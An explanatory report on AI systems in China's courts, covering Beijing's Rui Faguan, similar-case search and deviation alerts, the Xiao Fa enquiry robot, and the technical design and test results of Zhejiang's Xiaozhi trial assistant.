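# AI systems in China's provincial courts: Beijing's Rui Faguan, Zhejiang's trial assistants and the Hangzhou Internet Court's virtual judge

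## Why provincial courts built their own AI systems, and who supplied them

Courts in China use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer litigants' questions, transcribe hearings, find similar past judgments, and draft rulings. Much of this software appeared after January 2016, when the Supreme People's Court (SPC) began to promote the "smart court", its term for a court that runs on digital systems, including AI. The SPC is China's highest court and sets policy and technical plans for all the others. Provincial and city courts responded by building or buying their own systems. Beijing's courts introduced Rui Faguan ("Smart Judge") in 2016, courts in Zhejiang province tried software that helps judges run hearings, and in 2019 the Hangzhou Internet Court adopted a virtual judge, an on-screen figure with a synthetic voice. The best known system is Shanghai's 206 System, which the city's high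 court developed with the speech-recognition company iFlytek to check evidence in criminal cases and suggest laws and sentences. The SPC has since built its own national AI platform.

China has four levels of courts. Basic people's courts sit in counties and city districts, with intermediate courts above them. Each province, or province-level city such as Beijing or Shanghai, has a high people's court that oversees both, and the SPC oversees the whole system. The SPC gave the high courts a planning role, and *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, describes them as guiding smart-court construction jointly with the SPC. Xinhua's *China expands smart court system* (2017) reported that 3,523 local courts and 9,277 tribunals were on the courts' shared intranet.

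### The policy from 2016 to 2022

Zhou Qiang, then president of the SPC, introduced the smart court in January 2016, according to *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?* (Chen and Li, 2020). In his work report that year, he told courts to "leave traces throughout the trial and enforcement process" and to finish an intelligent information system by the end of 2017. So smart courts were meant from the start to record judges' work as well as assist with it.

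In April 2017 the SPC followed with its Opinion on Accelerating Smart Court Construction. It defined a smart court as one that handles all its business online, discloses the whole process as the law requires, and offers "intelligent services" to judges, litigants and government departments. It also asked courts to join their separate applications into one platform and to follow unified plans. Papagianneas considers this the most important SPC document on the subject, but notes that its aims were general and it gave little detail.

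The Supreme People's Court issued detailed rules on AI in December 2022, in *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Field). By 2025, the courts were to have "basically" built a fairly complete system of AI applications that noticeably reduced judges' clerical work. By 2030, AI was to provide high-level support throughout a case, under rules of use that society generally accepts.

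The Chinese text of the first target doesn't specify what share of courts must take part, but some English accounts make the target firmer than it was. The University of Oxford's *China*, a country profile of AI in criminal justice, describes it as a goal for all courts to deploy AI by the end of 2025, and Xinhua (2025) writes of a nationwide AI system by that year.

Article 5 sets the main limit, which is that AI may not replace a judge in deciding a case, however far the technology advances. Its output may serve only as a reference for trial work or the supervision of trials, and whoever decides the case bears the responsibility. The article also gives "users of every kind" the right to choose whether to use judicial AI and to stop interacting with it at any time, so a judge may ignore a suggested judgment and a litigant may stop using a chatbot. But it gives litigants no express right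 to stop a judge from using AI.

The Opinions are guidance to courts. As of August 2025, the University of Oxford found no nationwide regulation expressly governing AI in court proceedings. The SPC has since maintained its position. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, Zhou's successor, told the National People's Congress in March 2026 that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

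### More cases, fewer judges

The courts were under strain when the policy began. According to Chen and Li, they accepted 7,984,920 cases in 2005 and 22,601,567 in 2017. The rise came partly from economic growth and greater awareness of legal rights, and partly from the authorities' own decisions. From May 2015 the SPC required courts to docket every properly lodged complaint, whereas case-filing offices had often ignored complaints or kept asking for more papers. The government also restricted petitions to officials, an alternative to suing, which pushed more disputes into court.

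Meanwhile the SPC was reducing the number of judges. A quota announced in 2014 allowed at most 39 percent of court personnel to hear cases, and the number of judges nationwide fell from 211,990 to 120,138 by November 2017. The 2017 caseload averaged about 188 new cases for each remaining judge. The drop somewhat overstates the loss of labour, because judges who failed the new evaluations became assistants or administrators. But they could no longer decide cases, which left a smaller group of judges with a great deal of reading and drafting that software might take over.

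The SPC also wanted courts to decide similar cases the same way. *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a yearbook on court technology from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explains that one judge can know only a limited number of past cases, so judgments across a country of China's size will diverge. Software can search far more cases, and if a judgment differs from those in similar cases, the system issues a deviation alert that prompts the judge to check it again. Lawyers had begun to press for consistency in court too. The SPC now publishes guiding cases that it expects courts to consult, and an industry insider quoted in Caixin's *Could AI Transform China's Legal System?* described lawyers citing similar cases and asking judges why theirs should be decided differently.

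Courts can also use tools that compare judgments to monitor judges. Chen and Li write that some courts use these alerts to draw supervisors' attention to judgments outside the range of past cases, mostly in criminal sentencing. In *Automating Fairness?* (2021), Stern, Liebman and colleagues also list monitoring judges and standardising decisions among the uses of automated analysis in Chinese courts, and they warn that the data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested. *Smart courts vehicles for genuine judicial reform* (2020), a post on a University of Cologne blog, is more critical. It likens the technology to a "cheat code" for avoiding structural reform, arguing that it is easier to introduce an application that forces people to behave differently than to change their norms.

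### Central exhortation, local choice

Heavy caseloads and uneven judgments were national problems, and the SPC built some national software to address them, including Faxin, a legal research platform launched in 2016. But Chen and Li found that the central authorities' role was mostly "exhortatory and facilitative". Local authorities and private companies usually chose how to tackle the problems.

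Papagianneas explains that the SPC's technology plan for 2013 to 2017 reserved the planning of new information management systems to the SPC but allowed courts to develop their own application software if it met national and SPC technical standards. Shanghai had already launched a system called C2J in 2012, four years before the smart-court announcement, to supply judges with relevant laws and similar cases. According to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences yearbook, by 2016 Hebei had a "Smart Trial 1.0" system that used a party's identity number to find that person's other lawsuits and catch repeated or false claims, and Jiangsu was testing software to transcribe courtroom speech.

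The Supreme People's Court chose the high courts of Jilin and Zhejiang to pilot "e-courts", and the two built different systems. Jilin moved as many steps as it could online, for every type of case in every court in the province. Zhejiang worked with the e-commerce company Alibaba to redesign the whole process, but only for disputes over online shopping.

The results also depended on who inside a court took the initiative. *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (Papagianneas, 2021) compares two cases. In Yibin, a city in Sichuan, court leaders wanted to supervise judges more closely, and their platform can freeze a case until the court president allows it to continue. The Jiangxi High People's Court wanted to relieve overworked judges with an "e-assistant" that sorts scanned files, suggests similar cases and generates documents. The e-assistant also records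 every decision at each procedural step, and managers can use that record. Papagianneas concludes that both systems strengthened control and left judges less discretion, despite the courts' opposite aims.

Unequal provincial budgets and the use of local suppliers widened the differences between courts' systems. Courts often worked with local technology companies whose products might not be compatible. This let courts move quickly and shielded the central government from criticism if a system failed, but it made the systems hard to connect. Chen and Li cite a finding by the Academy's Institute of Law that the platforms of different courts did not communicate with one another. In Article 13 of the 2022 Opinions, the SPC tried to regain some control through common designs and technical standards for AI and guidance for courts at every level.

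### Partnerships and tenders

Few courts could build such software alone. Chen and Li report that many turned to commercial case-search products because their own were underdeveloped. The companies, in turn, needed data from the courts. Huang Linna, vice president of the legal-technology company Huayu Yuandian, told Caixin that most judgments available online were relatively simple and that the documents recording how judges worked were not public. Some companies obtained internal data by cooperating with courts, which helps explain why courts and companies developed so much of the software jointly.

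Gridsum, a Beijing data company, designed Faxin with the SPC's publishing house, then worked with Beijing's intellectual property court on a platform that can calculate the typical compensation per song in copyright cases. Suppliers could also take a product to other provinces. According to the University of Oxford, judicial institutions in Anhui, Guizhou, Henan, Qinghai and elsewhere have adopted criminal-case systems from iFlytek that resemble Shanghai's.

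iFlytek stated in 2020 that more than 10,000 courts used its speech recognition. China has about 3,500 courts, so the figure could be right only if the company counted tribunals or individual courtrooms. In the same Caixin article, a person familiar with the field described many self-styled AI products as little more than basic templates for forms, and the head of a court video channel suspected that officials who wanted quick results were feeding a bubble.

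Courts also buy through public tenders. One example, from 2025 or later, is the Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, a specification for an AI subsystem to help judges handle cases. The winning bidder must deliver it to the high court and every intermediate and basic court in the city within twelve months, including a one-month trial run. One function extracts the facts that matter in a given type of case and displays them for the judge, who can edit and save them. The court says its "digital court" programme began in 2023 with warnings about flaws in cases, to aid supervision, and that it now wants the programme to help judges with their work as well.

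The table lists some of the systems for which a source names the supplier, with Rui Faguan added for comparison. Chen and Li describe what Rui Faguan does but do not name a company behind it. Stanford CodeX's *Yuantian / 华宇元典*, a profile of Huayu Yuandian, lists judges among the company's users but does not link the company to any particular court system.

| Court | System | Supplier | Function | Source |
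|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai High People's Court | 206 System | iFlytek | Checks evidence and suggests sentences in criminal cases | Papagianneas |
| SPC, with use in provincial courts | Faxin | Gridsum, with the SPC's publishing house | Finds relevant laws and similar cases | Caixin |
| Beijing's intellectual property court | Case guidance platform | Gridsum | Finds past cases and calculates typical compensation | Caixin |
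| Liaoning High People's Court | Automated transcription | Ledict | Turns speech at hearings into a written record | Chen and Li |
| Shangcheng District People's Court, Hangzhou | Trial assistant | Alibaba | Helps the judge during hearings | Papagianneas |
| Beijing No 1 Intermediate People's Court and over 100 others | Xiao Fa | Aegis | Answers questions from the public and court staff | Cao |
| Beijing courts | Rui Faguan | None confirmed | Finds relevant material and recommends an outcome | Chen and Li |

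### Xiao Fa, one robot for many courts

Xiao Fa is the clearest case of a single product sold across the country. Aegis, a technology company in Nanjing, unveiled the enquiry robot in July 2017 after six months of tests. *Courts embrace AI to improve efficiency* (Cao, 2017) reported that more than 100 courts were using it by November, at a price of 50,000 to 150,000 yuan ($7,528 to $22,585) depending on size. Roughly one court in 35 was therefore using it.

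The Beijing No 1 Intermediate People's Court began using its robot in October 2017. China Daily's *Robot gives guidance in Beijing court* (2017) reports that it is 1.46 metres tall, moves its head and hands, and speaks in a child's voice. Du Xiangyang, the founder of Aegis, chose the voice to calm anxious litigants. Visitors can speak a question, such as how to bring a lawsuit, or type or write it on the screen. The software looks for a match in a database of more than 40,000 legal procedures, about 30,000 answers to common questions, 7,000 laws and 5 million cases, then replies aloud or prints the result. Du said that the robot offers "possible solutions, not model answers".

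Such questions vary little between courts, and the robot can answer them from its own database without reading the court's case files. That probably made it easier to sell widely than software that finds similar cases or drafts judgments.

Aegis also offered the service through the messaging app WeChat, with links to more than 350 courts, justice bureaus and other judicial authorities. By the company's count, the WeChat service received over 30,000 requests a day and answered 85 percent of them immediately, but that percentage does not measure how many answers were right.

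Chen and Li identify Sanbot as the manufacturer of the Xiao Fa robots. Wang Lusheng, who directs a judicial data centre that the SPC set up at Southeast University in Nanjing, presented Xiao Fa as his own team's work at a seminar in September 2019. According to China Justice Observer's *Big Data, AI and China's Justice* (2019), he reported 15.4 million consultations and said the robot was still moving from answering single questions to holding conversations of several turns.

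## Beijing's Rui Faguan and the software that finds similar cases

Rui Faguan (睿法官) is software for judges, whereas Xiao Fa mainly serves the public. According to Chen and Li, Rui Faguan simulates a judge's reasoning by identifying the legal questions in a case, retrieving material that helps to answer them and recommending an outcome. Their source is a chapter in the 2018 edition of an annual report on court technology. Papagianneas points out in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (2023) that court officials write these reports for other officials. The description is therefore better evidence of what the courts wanted from Rui Faguan than of how well it works.

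*The country's first AI virtual judge*, an article written soon after the Beijing Internet Court launched an on-screen judge, lists more everyday functions. A judge can dictate a judgment, search for cases while writing it, and start from a system-generated template. The software also transcribes hearings. The article does not mention recommended outcomes. It is unclear how specific the recommendations are, which matters because proposing a prison term would leave the judge far less to decide than pointing to the relevant rule.

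Rui Faguan's supplier, its exact launch date in 2016 and the number of Beijing courts that use it remain unconfirmed. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences yearbook covering 2016 describes a "big data research platform" in Beijing's courts. The platform offered judges similar cases, either automatically or when they searched, at every stage from filing to the panel's discussion. It may be Rui Faguan under another name, but the passage does not identify it as such.

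### How software finds a similar case

Faxin 2.0, the later version of the SPC's legal research platform, is better documented than Rui Faguan. Papagianneas describes how Faxin 2.0 works once a court has connected it to its case-handling system.

The search begins with a digital case file. In 2016 the SPC told courts to digitise documents as a case proceeded, which at first gave court staff more work. Using this file, Faxin labels the legal relationship between the parties, the facts, the points in dispute and the legal basis of the case. It combines these labels into a "portrait" of the case and looks for past cases that match.

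The results appear in order of authority, with the SPC's guiding cases first, then typical cases, then reference cases from the high courts. Faxin ranks ordinary judgments by court level, so a judgment from a high court can appear above a closer match from a county court. It also shows the legal provisions that apply, with their purpose and revision history. The judge checks the labels, corrects them if necessary and decides which cases to use, if any.

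An invented example shows how the matching can go wrong. Ms Li lent a friend 50,000 yuan, due in March 2019. She sues in May 2023, and the friend objects that she has waited too long. In an earlier case, another lender sued a friend for the same sum after a similar delay and lost, because Chinese law normally gives a creditor three years to sue. The two files contain almost the same words. But Ms Li messaged her friend in June 2021 to demand the money, and a demand restarts the three years, so her claim is in time.

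A program that counted shared words would rank the earlier loan case first. A dispute over an unpaid repair bill might be more useful, despite the different wording and sum, if that creditor had also demanded payment in time. To find it, the software must identify the demand as legally important and give it more weight than the amount or the friendship. If the software misses the message in Ms Li's file, the judge has to notice the difference.

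*Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, a 2019 article in The Diplomat by Meng Yu and Guodong Du, reports that some judges who used the software found the suggested cases not similar enough to be worth consulting. Experienced judges saw little need for the software, while newer ones were willing to learn from it. The article does not give the number of judges or name their courts.

### The search becomes compulsory

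Chinese judges once needed their superiors' approval to issue a judgment. The SPC abolished this requirement in the reforms that began in 2014 because it invited improper interference. But the SPC worried that unsupervised judges would apply the law differently, as had already happened in some courts that ended approvals early. According to The Diplomat, the SPC turned to similar cases as a substitute for approval. If a judgment conflicted with an earlier one from the same court or a higher court, the court president and the head of the judge's division were to begin supervising the judge.

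The SPC then told judges to search for similar cases before ruling, first in a document issued for trial implementation. China Justice Observer reports that the SPC's research institute was working with technology suppliers on a retrieval system by August 2018. In February 2019, the SPC's new reform plan called for improvements to the compulsory reports on these searches.

A national rule took effect on 31 July 2020. As Lu Xu explains in *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System* (2025), judges must search in four situations:

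- The court's adjudication committee, a body of senior judges, will discuss the case.
- The court president or a division head is supervising the case.
- No clear legal rule applies, or courts apply the rules inconsistently.
- A search seems necessary for some other reason.

The rule does not cover every lawsuit, although its last category can be read broadly. Under the rule, judges search guiding cases first, then the SPC's typical cases and judgments, then those of their own province's high court, and finally judgments from the other courts above them and from their own court. They can stop once they find a similar case at one level. Judges must "consult and follow" a guiding case that fits, but they may treat the others as reference material.

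This created a regular need for retrieval software. The SPC had published 229 guiding cases by May 2024, few enough to look through by hand, but the lower levels include huge numbers of ordinary judgments. Papagianneas reports that the SPC developed Faxin 2.0 in response to the 2020 rule and a related opinion on applying the law uniformly. Since 2018 the SPC has also offered lawyers and the public a similar-case system. According to Chen and Li, it matches cases by facts, type of dispute and the statutes involved.

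The order of the search limits how much national consistency the rule can produce, because a judge in Hebei need not find out how a court in Jiangsu decided the same question. Jiang Guohua and Sun Qiwei (2024) note in *司法正义的区差规律* (Regional Differences in Judicial Justice) that the order confines judges to decisions by the SPC and by courts in their own province. They take this as a sign that the SPC accepts some regional variation.

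In 2024 the SPC added the People's Courts Case Database. According to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, it holds 4,338 cases, which editors have prepared from judgments. The SPC reviews the cases before they go in, so judges who use the database choose from a much smaller set of approved examples.

### How judges cite the cases they find

Xu studied how courts used past cases in their judgments. Between November 2021 and January 2022, he searched China Judgments Online, the SPC's public database. He found 4,794 judgments from 2019 to 2021 that contained the Chinese terms for guiding cases, and 5,311 judgments that mentioned similar-case searches.

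Xu excluded many in the first group, mostly because the litigants had called ordinary published cases guiding cases. Xu also combined judgments from different stages of the same lawsuit, and near-identical judgments in related suits, to avoid counting one argument several times. This left 806 cases or series of cases that cited guiding cases and 2,883 that mentioned similar-case searches.

Courts often ignored the citations. In 65 percent of the guiding-case group, they did not respond to a guiding case that a litigant had expressly cited, although the SPC requires an answer. They discussed guiding cases in 271 instances. The court had raised the case itself in 173 of these, and litigants had raised it in the other 98, where courts followed only 24. When litigants submitted other similar cases or asked for a search, courts appeared to ignore them about 85 percent of the time, but no rule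 required a reply.

Xu also tested the common claim that guiding cases are binding in practice because judges fear reversal on appeal. He found no appeal court that had expressly overturned a judgment for failing to follow one. Judges also read the cases narrowly. Guiding Case No. 24 held that an insurer could not use an injured pedestrian's osteoporosis, which had made her injury worse, as a reason to pay her less. Courts have generally declined to extend the ruling beyond traffic accidents, and some have distinguished osteoporosis from illnesses such as heart disease.

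Searches for similar cases may matter more than searches for guiding cases. Appeal courts have sometimes sent a case back because the first court did not search, and one judge wrote that a decision by the intermediate court above him had a "weak, latent binding force". Some judges also used searches to establish facts. One looked up the usual daily compensation in his city for the loss of a lorry. Others counted a shopper's earlier claims to decide whether the person was a genuine consumer or someone who bought faulty goods in order to sue.

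Xu's figures cannot show how often judges search, because every judgment in the sample mentioned a guiding case or a search. The public database is also incomplete, and judges usually put their analysis of similar cases in an internal part of the file that even the litigants cannot see. A judge may therefore search, find a close match and follow it without mentioning it in the published judgment.

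### Deviation alerts

Retrieval gives a judge the outcomes of earlier similar cases to consider. A deviation alert compares the judge's own decision with those outcomes, so the software needs a normal range of outcomes.

Two studies of criminal sentencing show ways to draw one, though neither describes a system used in court. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* (Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making) used 460,486 records from China Judgments Online and a neural network to predict sentences, then devised a measure to identify cases that departed from the general pattern. Misappropriation of company funds was among the three offences most prone to such departures. Legal experts examined two of the cases the method identified to judge whether the sentences really were out of line.

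Wu Yuhao's *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (The Limits of Sentencing Discretion, 2021) compared judges instead of single cases. Wu analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Most judges' sentences stayed close to their colleagues' collective practice. A few judges departed from it significantly, and fewer still did so for several offences. Wu proposes respecting the majority's discretion and concentrating on those few. This has an advantage over checking each case separately, because one unusual sentence may have a good explanation that the data do not record.

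Courts have adopted or tested several kinds of alert. The yearbook describes one that can prompt the judge to check again when either the evidence or the judgment is unusual. According to The Diplomat, other alerts go to the judge's superiors, who can then begin supervision. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which judges must justify the difference to court leaders before they can proceed. Some of the platforms he describes also propose a correction. None of these accounts specifies how large the difference must be to trigger a warning.

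An alert's reliability also depends on which cases the software uses for comparison. If it compared Ms Li's lawsuit with those of lenders who had never demanded their money, a correct judgment in her favour would look like a deviation. Luo adds that court authorities, not the law, often define which cases count as similar.

The 2016 systems in Jiangsu and Hebei did less than Rui Faguan. The yearbook does not credit either province with a deviation alert, and its passage on those alerts names only Zhejiang, whose courts were building models from judicial data. Jiangsu had introduced Faxin, a national product, in all its courts and trained staff to use it. Hebei's Smart Trial 1.0 looked up a party's other lawsuits, much as the judges in Xu's study checked on suspicious shoppers. Unlike Rui Faguan's recommendation, the result would not indicate how to decide the case.

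### Consistency and pressure to conform

The case for these tools is strongest in criminal sentencing. Wu found that the judge's identity explained 5 to 11 percent of the variation in sentences in his Beijing data. That is a modest share, but it means a defendant's time in prison depended partly on which judge heard the case.

Courts can show judges their colleagues' usual sentences without reporting anyone who departs from them. Cai Xilei's *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案* (Sentencing Information Systems, 2023) describes databases in Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that let judges look up the most similar past cases and see the spread of sentences. The judge then chooses the sentence. Cai believes these systems have helped to balance sentences and recommends one for China to supplement its written sentencing guidelines.

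Wang Yijue (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* (A Substantive Approach to Standardised Sentencing in the AI Era), argues that a precisely predicted sentence is not necessarily just. If courts have punished an offence too harshly for years, software that learns from their judgments will treat harsh sentences as normal and may flag fairer ones. Wang also fears that judges will lose the flexibility that comes from experience as technology moves from assisting them to leading them.

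An alert can also bring in the court's leaders. Judges no longer need approval for every judgment, but Papagianneas explains that leaders may still supervise four types of sensitive case. One type is a case that may conflict with an earlier decision by the same court or a higher one, which is what a deviation alert is meant to detect. Rules that the SPC issued in November 2021 let leaders read the file, attend the hearing, ask for a report or ask the judge to reconsider. Leaders can also send the case to a meeting of professional judges, which gives non-binding advice, or to the adjudication committee.

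Papagianneas argues that automation helps courts combine the conflicting aims of letting judges decide routine cases on their own and alerting leaders quickly to cases in which they want a say. Jiangxi's courts had relied on filing staff to spot sensitive cases, and the staff reported some too late. The SPC requires leaders to record their interventions, which has made some leaders more cautious. But Papagianneas cites research in which court leaders avoided making these records, and judges had reason to go along because those leaders influence their careers. His study relies mainly on official descriptions of model projects and does not examine how judges use the systems.

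Fan Chuanming (2025), in *被敞视的法官* (Judges Under the Panopticon), is more worried about the effect on judges. Supervisors used to check judges' work mainly before or after a decision, but can now watch the whole process as it happens. Fan argues that this encourages judges to follow procedure but can produce uniformity only in form. He argues that reform should return to the judge's main task of deciding the substance of a case.

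Luo reports this pressure from his own fieldwork and an analysis of documents. One provincial high court told him that supervision was moving from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". He concludes that alerts discourage nuanced reasoning, and that judges start with the recommended result and then look for cases to support it. This is compatible with Xu's finding that courts freely ignore guiding cases, because Xu counted public citations, while Luo describes pressure inside the court, where a judge may have to explain a draft to the people who manage his or her career.

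Luo's account is good evidence that some people in Chinese courts experience the systems as a form of control. It cannot show how common the experience is, because his published summary does not give the number of interviews or explain how he chose the courts. His account also does not compare judgments from before and after a court introduced alerts, so it is hard to separate the effect of the software from the influence that court leaders had long before it. In his most vivid example, judges at an unnamed court in Jiangsu used a platform that drafted entire judgments from templates. They called the result "multiple-choice justice" because the platform left them little room to add their own views.

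## Zhejiang's trial assistant and the Hangzhou Internet Court's virtual judge

Rui Faguan and Faxin mainly help judges with research and writing. Xiaozhi (小智, "Little Wisdom"), a trial assistant in Zhejiang, is also used during hearings, where it asks the parties questions in a synthetic voice and transcribes their answers. According to Papagianneas, Alibaba developed Xiaozhi, which debuted in September 2019 at the Shangcheng District People's Court in Hangzhou.

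### Ten bank loans in one hearing

Zhabina (2023), in *How China's AI is automating the legal system*, writes that Xiaozhi 3.0 first assisted in a trial of ten people who had failed to repay bank loans, and that a decision was available in 30 minutes. She seems to describe this as the 2019 debut, but local reports date the hearing to 2021. Chen Zhenfei (2021), a reporter for Zhejiang Legal Daily, writes that the Shangcheng court held it on 7 September to launch version 3.0.

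The same bank had brought all ten cases, and the judge, Wang Zhi, heard them together. At Xiaozhi's prompting, the parties in every case confirmed their identities on an online platform at the same time, then presented their evidence and defences. Ten separate hearings would have taken two days. Chen Zhenfei puts the joint hearing at less than an hour, while Gao Min (2022), writing in the same newspaper, gives 30 minutes for what appears to be the same event. Neither mentions a judgment at the end of the hearing, so Zhabina's account is the only source for the claim of a 30-minute decision.

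Bank loan cases suit this treatment because they are so alike. A bank lends on standard contracts and keeps records of each payment, so the software can use the same types of documents and the same questions every time. The ten Shangcheng cases had simple facts, and the same law applied to all of them.

Zhejiang's courts also receive many such cases. Chen Zhenfei reports that they had been receiving about 120,000 bank-loan disputes a year, roughly a tenth of their total caseload, and that more than 80 percent of the financial institutions with headquarters in Hangzhou were in Shangcheng. Loans of various kinds made up 87 percent of the province's new financial cases in 2023, according to Chen Zhenfei and Wang Huawei (2024). Chen Zhenfei and Gao Yuanxuan (2025) report that financial cases rose by a quarter in 2024, to 200,400.

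Version 3.0 also introduced hearings that the parties do not have to attend at the same time. Each party can log on at any hour, and Xiaozhi guides them through the defence, the evidence and the response to the other side's evidence. The court developed the format for people who wanted a hearing after work.

### From the case file to the points in dispute

*A full-process intelligent trial system for smart court* (Wei, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) describes the technology behind Xiaozhi. Zhejiang University, Alibaba and the Zhejiang High People's Court developed the full-process intelligent trial system (FITS) together, and people from all three wrote the paper. FITS handles cases about bank loans and private loans (those between people or businesses, without a bank).

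An invented private-loan case illustrates each step. In March 2021 Ms Fang lends Mr Tang 200,000 yuan for six months at 2 percent interest a month. He signs an IOU, and she sends the money by bank transfer. He does not pay when the six months are over, so she sues for the principal, the interest and the costs of the lawsuit. Mr Tang submits a screenshot of a 50,000 yuan transfer he made to her in July and says it was a partial repayment. Ms Fang replies that it settled an older debt.

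FITS first extracts facts from the file. Optical character recognition turns the scanned IOU and bank record into text. A neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, then labels the words that state a relevant fact, such as the loan amount or the date of signing. The network processes each sentence forwards and backwards, and a final layer picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole sentence. For bank loans, the developers defined about 550 kinds of fact across 45 types of document. They also reused examples labelled for one type of loan to train the software on the other.

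Another network sorts the evidence by type, for example into loan agreements and proofs of payment. FITS then assesses whether each item is relevant, authentic and lawful. To assess relevance, it uses a map of how types of loan evidence relate to one another, which the developers based on judges' experience. An item counts as relevant if its details connect with those of another item. Ms Fang's IOU and bank record share an amount and a borrower, so the software would link them.

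For authenticity and lawfulness, FITS estimates a probability from past cases that involved the same type of material. This is a weak test of any single document, because a genuine screenshot of Mr Tang's payment and a doctored one would start with the same probability.

At the hearing, the procedural questions are controlled by a finite state machine, a program with a fixed list of stages and rules for moving from one to the next. For instance, after the parties have confirmed their identities, it can move on to the claim and the defence. Wei and colleagues preferred this to letting a network write the questions freely, because the results were often incomplete or repetitive.

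Factual questions depend more on the case, so a neural network selects them. It takes in the claim, the defence and the judge's earlier questions, ranks the most likely categories of question, and returns standard wording for them. One standard question is whether the parties have any other financial dealings with each other. In the invented case, the answer would reveal the older debt.

Ji, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *AI-lead Court Debate Case Investigation*, tried the more ambitious method of generating the judge's next question word by word. They collected 136,019 records of private-loan hearings. In one, the judge asked why a person had borrowed money, and the plaintiff said it was to run a supermarket. The defendant mentioned a "gambling circle", so the judge asked whether the plaintiff knew of any gambling, then who had paid the household's expenses. Such questions help establish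 whether a borrower's spouse shares the debt.

Their model scored 39.0 out of 100 for how much its wording overlapped with the judge's real question, and the best rival scored 37.7. Overlap is a rough measure, since a good question can use different words. One of the researchers worked at Alibaba, but the team reports only laboratory tests and no use in court.

While the parties argue, FITS also summarises the dispute. It compares each transcribed statement with the points in dispute, sets aside any that are unrelated, and picks out the most important of the rest. The judge in the invented case should see the two accounts of the July payment side by side. A separate component writes a summary of the facts, checks that it covers the expected topics, and flags details in it that do not appear in the transcript.

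### Predicting the outcome

FITS predicts whether the court will reject, partly support or fully support each of the plaintiff's claims. A neural network reads the claims together with the facts and gives each outcome a score. The developers then adjust the scores with rules in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "if a claim has these features, the court will not support it". They wrote three rules for private loans:

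- The court will not support interest above four times the one-year loan prime rate, a benchmark for bank lending, at the time of the contract.
- If the parties agreed no interest rate, the lender can claim interest only from the date when repayment became overdue.
- If the plaintiff's other claims succeed, the claim for litigation costs should succeed too.

The one-year prime rate was 3.85 percent in March 2021, which made the limit 15.4 percent a year. Ms Fang's 2 percent a month comes to 24 percent, so she should receive only part of her interest.

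Ordinary logic treats each condition of a rule as true or false, but a neural network produces degrees of confidence, so FITS uses a softened form of logic. If the network is 0.95 confident that a claim is for interest and 0.90 confident that the rate exceeds the limit, FITS adds the two numbers and subtracts 1, which gives 0.85. It multiplies this by a weight for the rule and uses the result to lower the score for supporting the claim. If the confidence in the second condition were only 0.05, the result would be zero and the rule would have no effect.

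The rules influence the prediction but don't determine it. If their weight were too low, the software could still predict that Ms Fang would receive all her interest. But the rules help when the law changes, because the developers can rewrite a rule without waiting for enough new judgments to retrain the network. Until August 2020 courts generally enforced rates of up to 24 percent, so a network trained on older judgments would tend to accept her rate.

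### Drafting, and the bias toward plaintiffs who win

The last component drafts the "court's view", the part of a judgment that gives the result and the reasons for it. It uses the plaintiff's claims and the facts the court has found, so the judge must first decide whether Mr Tang's 50,000 yuan was a repayment.

People tend to sue when they expect to win, so courts support the plaintiff in most of the past judgments the software learns from. A program trained on them in the usual way tends to write that the court supports the claim, even when the facts favor the defendant.

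Wei and colleagues explain the problem with probabilities. Let *I* stand for the claims and facts, *V* for the text of the court's view and *j* for the result, supported or not. Ordinary training learns

P(V | I) = Σ P(V | I, j) × P(j | I),

where the sum runs over both results. The last term carries the imbalance, because the network comes to associate almost any input with success for the plaintiff. A "backdoor adjustment", a technique from the statistics of cause and effect, replaces that term with P(j), which does not depend on the particular input.

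The developers trained two text-writing networks, one only on cases where the court had supported the plaintiff and the other only on the rest. Each network therefore learns to justify one result without being skewed toward the more common one. A third network estimates the probability that the court will support the claim, and FITS uses the "supported" draft if that probability exceeds 0.5.

The method relies heavily on the third network, which is trained on the same lopsided record and can still choose the wrong draft. It also treats a case as supported only if the court grants every request. Ms Fang's case would count as unsupported even if she recovered all her principal, because the court would reduce her interest. The correction addresses the imbalance between the two results but not unfairness in the judgments themselves, which was Wang Yijue's concern about predicted sentences.

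FITS predates the large language models that newer systems, such as one in Shenzhen, use for drafting. Dozens more cities will adopt the Shenzhen system, according to Zheng in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*.

### Test results and use in court

Wei and colleagues tested outcome prediction on a collection of 61,611 private-loan cases. The full model scored 0.872 on micro-F1, which here equals the share of claims it predicted correctly. BERT, a widely used language model from Google, scored 0.827. Removing the three legal rules lowered the full model's score only slightly, to 0.864.

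The model correctly identified 92 percent of the claims that courts had fully supported, but only 70 percent of those they had rejected. A judge who relied on it would therefore be more likely to get a wrong prediction when the defendant should win.

Wei and colleagues also give accuracy figures from use in court, most of them as levels that the system "can reach":

| Task | Reported accuracy in use |
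|---|---|
| Procedural questions | 96% |
| Factual questions | 70% |
| Sorting evidence by type | 90% |
| Assessing evidence | 92% for bank loans, 95% for private loans |
| Summarising the hearing | 90% |
| Identifying the points in dispute | 70% |
| Predicting the outcome | 96% |
| Drafting the judgment | No figure |

The 96 percent figure for outcomes is well above the 87 percent in the test. Easier cases might explain the gap, since the courts also use FITS for bank loans, but Wei and colleagues do not say how many cases the higher figure is based on or how they measured it. They refer readers to an earlier conference paper for the drafting method.

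Seven courts in Zhejiang had used Xiaozhi in bank-loan and private-loan cases by the time of the paper. Wei and colleagues write that it performed all the tasks in the table, sent judges a report before trial and issued deviation alerts. Judges reviewed and confirmed the drafts before announcing a decision.

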